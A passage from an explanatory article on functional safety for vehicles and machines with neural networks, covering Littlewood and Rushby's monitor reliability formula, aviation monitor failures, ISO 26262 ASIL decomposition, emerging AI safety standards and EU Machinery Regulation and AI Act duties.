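Littlewood and Rushby also adapt the result to a monitor that watches a continuously working system. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

M + F_A × p_B

Here F_A is the failure rate of the main system, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the main system and the monitor share. If the network makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours and the target is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, p_B has to be below one in 100,000. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible. With one in 10,000, the vehicle's failure rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁸, the network would have to improve to one dangerous error in 10,000 hours, and M would have to be negligible.

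This is still far better than counting 300,000 errors, but it applies only to a monitor that could be perfect. A learned supervision component that misses one error in ten is known to be imperfect, so it gets no credit under the formula, and the developer has to measure its misses in the usual way.

Conventional safety control can benefit from the formula, but less than the simplicity of its code suggests. A proof covers the code of Jackson and colleagues' certificate monitor, but the monitor would still miss a person lying between two rows of lidar points. Littlewood and Rushby insist that perfection is the wrong idea for a monitored property, because a property such as the absence of large gaps between the points may indicate the danger well in one situation and badly in another. The developer can claim possible perfection for the code but has to measure how reliable the lidar evidence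 is.

A monitor that works as specified can still make an emergency worse if the property it checks is badly chosen. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, and a monitor that treated such rates as implausible had reset a data connection as if it were faulty.

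In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby, who think the designers probably wanted to prevent false alarms, would have preferred to monitor how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

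The safety case needs a separate claim about false alarms. If there is a 1% chance that the braking vehicle's monitor has a flaw that causes false alarms, and a monitor with such a flaw would brake needlessly once in 1,000 hours, the expected rate is one needless stop in 100,000 hours. Any needless stops caused by shared parts would add to that rate. Whether the total is acceptable depends on how often such a stop ends in a collision.

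### Splitting an integrity level

Many car makers approach the same problem without probabilities. ISO 26262 allows them to use ASIL decomposition, which divides a safety requirement between two elements, each with a lower integrity level than the original. They can split a requirement at ASIL D, the highest level, in three ways.

| One element | The other element |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
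| ASIL D | QM |

QM (quality management) means that ordinary good development is enough, with no special safety measures. Each element must be able to meet the original requirement by itself. The developer must also show that the elements are independent enough that no common cause disables both and a failure of one does not spread to the other. The numerical targets for random hardware failures still apply at the original level.

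If QM counts as zero, A as one, and so on up to D as four, the levels in each row add up to four. This sum is a convention about how rigorously engineers must work, and it isn't based on measurements of how often two elements fail together.

For a system with a neural network, the last row is the most tempting because it avoids the unsolved problem of developing a network to a high integrity level. The developer assigns ASIL D to safety control and QM to the network, which then needs no safety evidence of its own. This arrangement also suits supporters of conventional layers.

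Whether safety control can carry the whole safety requirement, with no credit given to the network, depends on the hazard. This split can work for phantom braking, because safety control can end the braking whatever the network requests. For missed pedestrians, safety control would have to detect every pedestrian by itself, at ASIL D, and the network would then contribute nothing to this requirement. If safety control can't do that, the split is invalid. A developer who assigns ASIL D to a simple lidar check, assuming the network will find most pedestrians, is relying on the network for safety even though the safety case officially gives it no credit.

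The middle row assigns ASIL B to both the network and a redundant model, which supporters of AI-side components might prefer. It requires developing both networks to ASIL B and showing that they are independent, which is difficult if both were trained on similar images. Civil aviation has stricter requirements for the guarded function, which must meet level C even inside a level A wrapper.

Decomposition also doesn't cover functional insufficiencies, because these fall under ISO 21448, which has no integrity levels to split. Even with a valid decomposition, the developer therefore still has to show that the two elements don't overlook the same people.

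### The next standard on AI and functional safety

The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series may eventually settle some of these disputes across industry. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project to adopt Part 1, describes that part as requirements to be used with existing functional-safety standards. This would be an important change, because the current report, TR 5469, offers only guidance. Part 2 explains how to apply the ideas and, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, also covers how security threats can affect safety.

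A joint working group of specialists in AI and functional safety is writing the series. ISO/IEC lists Part 3, the collection of examples, as a committee draft, with no step after the comment period that closed in April 2026. A committee draft normally has to pass another ballot before publication. Until then, a developer can use the drafts to prepare but cannot claim conformity with a finished specification.

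### What EU law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers products such as robot arms and driverless forklifts. Under the regulation, a fault in the hardware or logic of a machine's control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine must not change its own settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. A machine whose behaviour can evolve must stay within its defined task and area of movement, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

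A forklift's risk assessment and technical standards such as ISO 13849 determine how many channels it needs; the regulation itself does not prescribe a redundant one. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the regulation requires an independent body to assess it. This requirement does not cover conventional monitors, so manufacturers have a practical reason to keep learned parts out of the safety function. The wording is unclear about whether the requirement covers a network that stops learning before delivery.

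The AI Act, as the EU adopted it in 2024, also requires providers of high-risk AI to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, keep records and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. High-risk AI includes safety components of products that fall under certain EU laws and need an independent assessment. A safety component performs a safety function or would endanger people or property if it failed, so both a learned supervision component and the network it monitors could qualify.

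The Act allows providers to achieve robustness through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but does not require redundancy or set a number of channels or a failure rate. A manufacturer who adds a second network therefore does not automatically meet the robustness requirement, and still has to show what the second network contributes.

Under the 2024 text, these duties apply to AI in products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, and lawmakers have also discussed leaving AI in machinery to the Machinery Regulation. Manufacturers should check the amended text before planning around the 2027 date.

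The Machinery Regulation does not cover the braking vehicle, because it excludes ordinary road vehicles, trains and aircraft. The AI Act leaves all three largely to the approval rules of their own sectors. When the EU revises those rules, it must bring them into line with the Act's requirements for high-risk AI.
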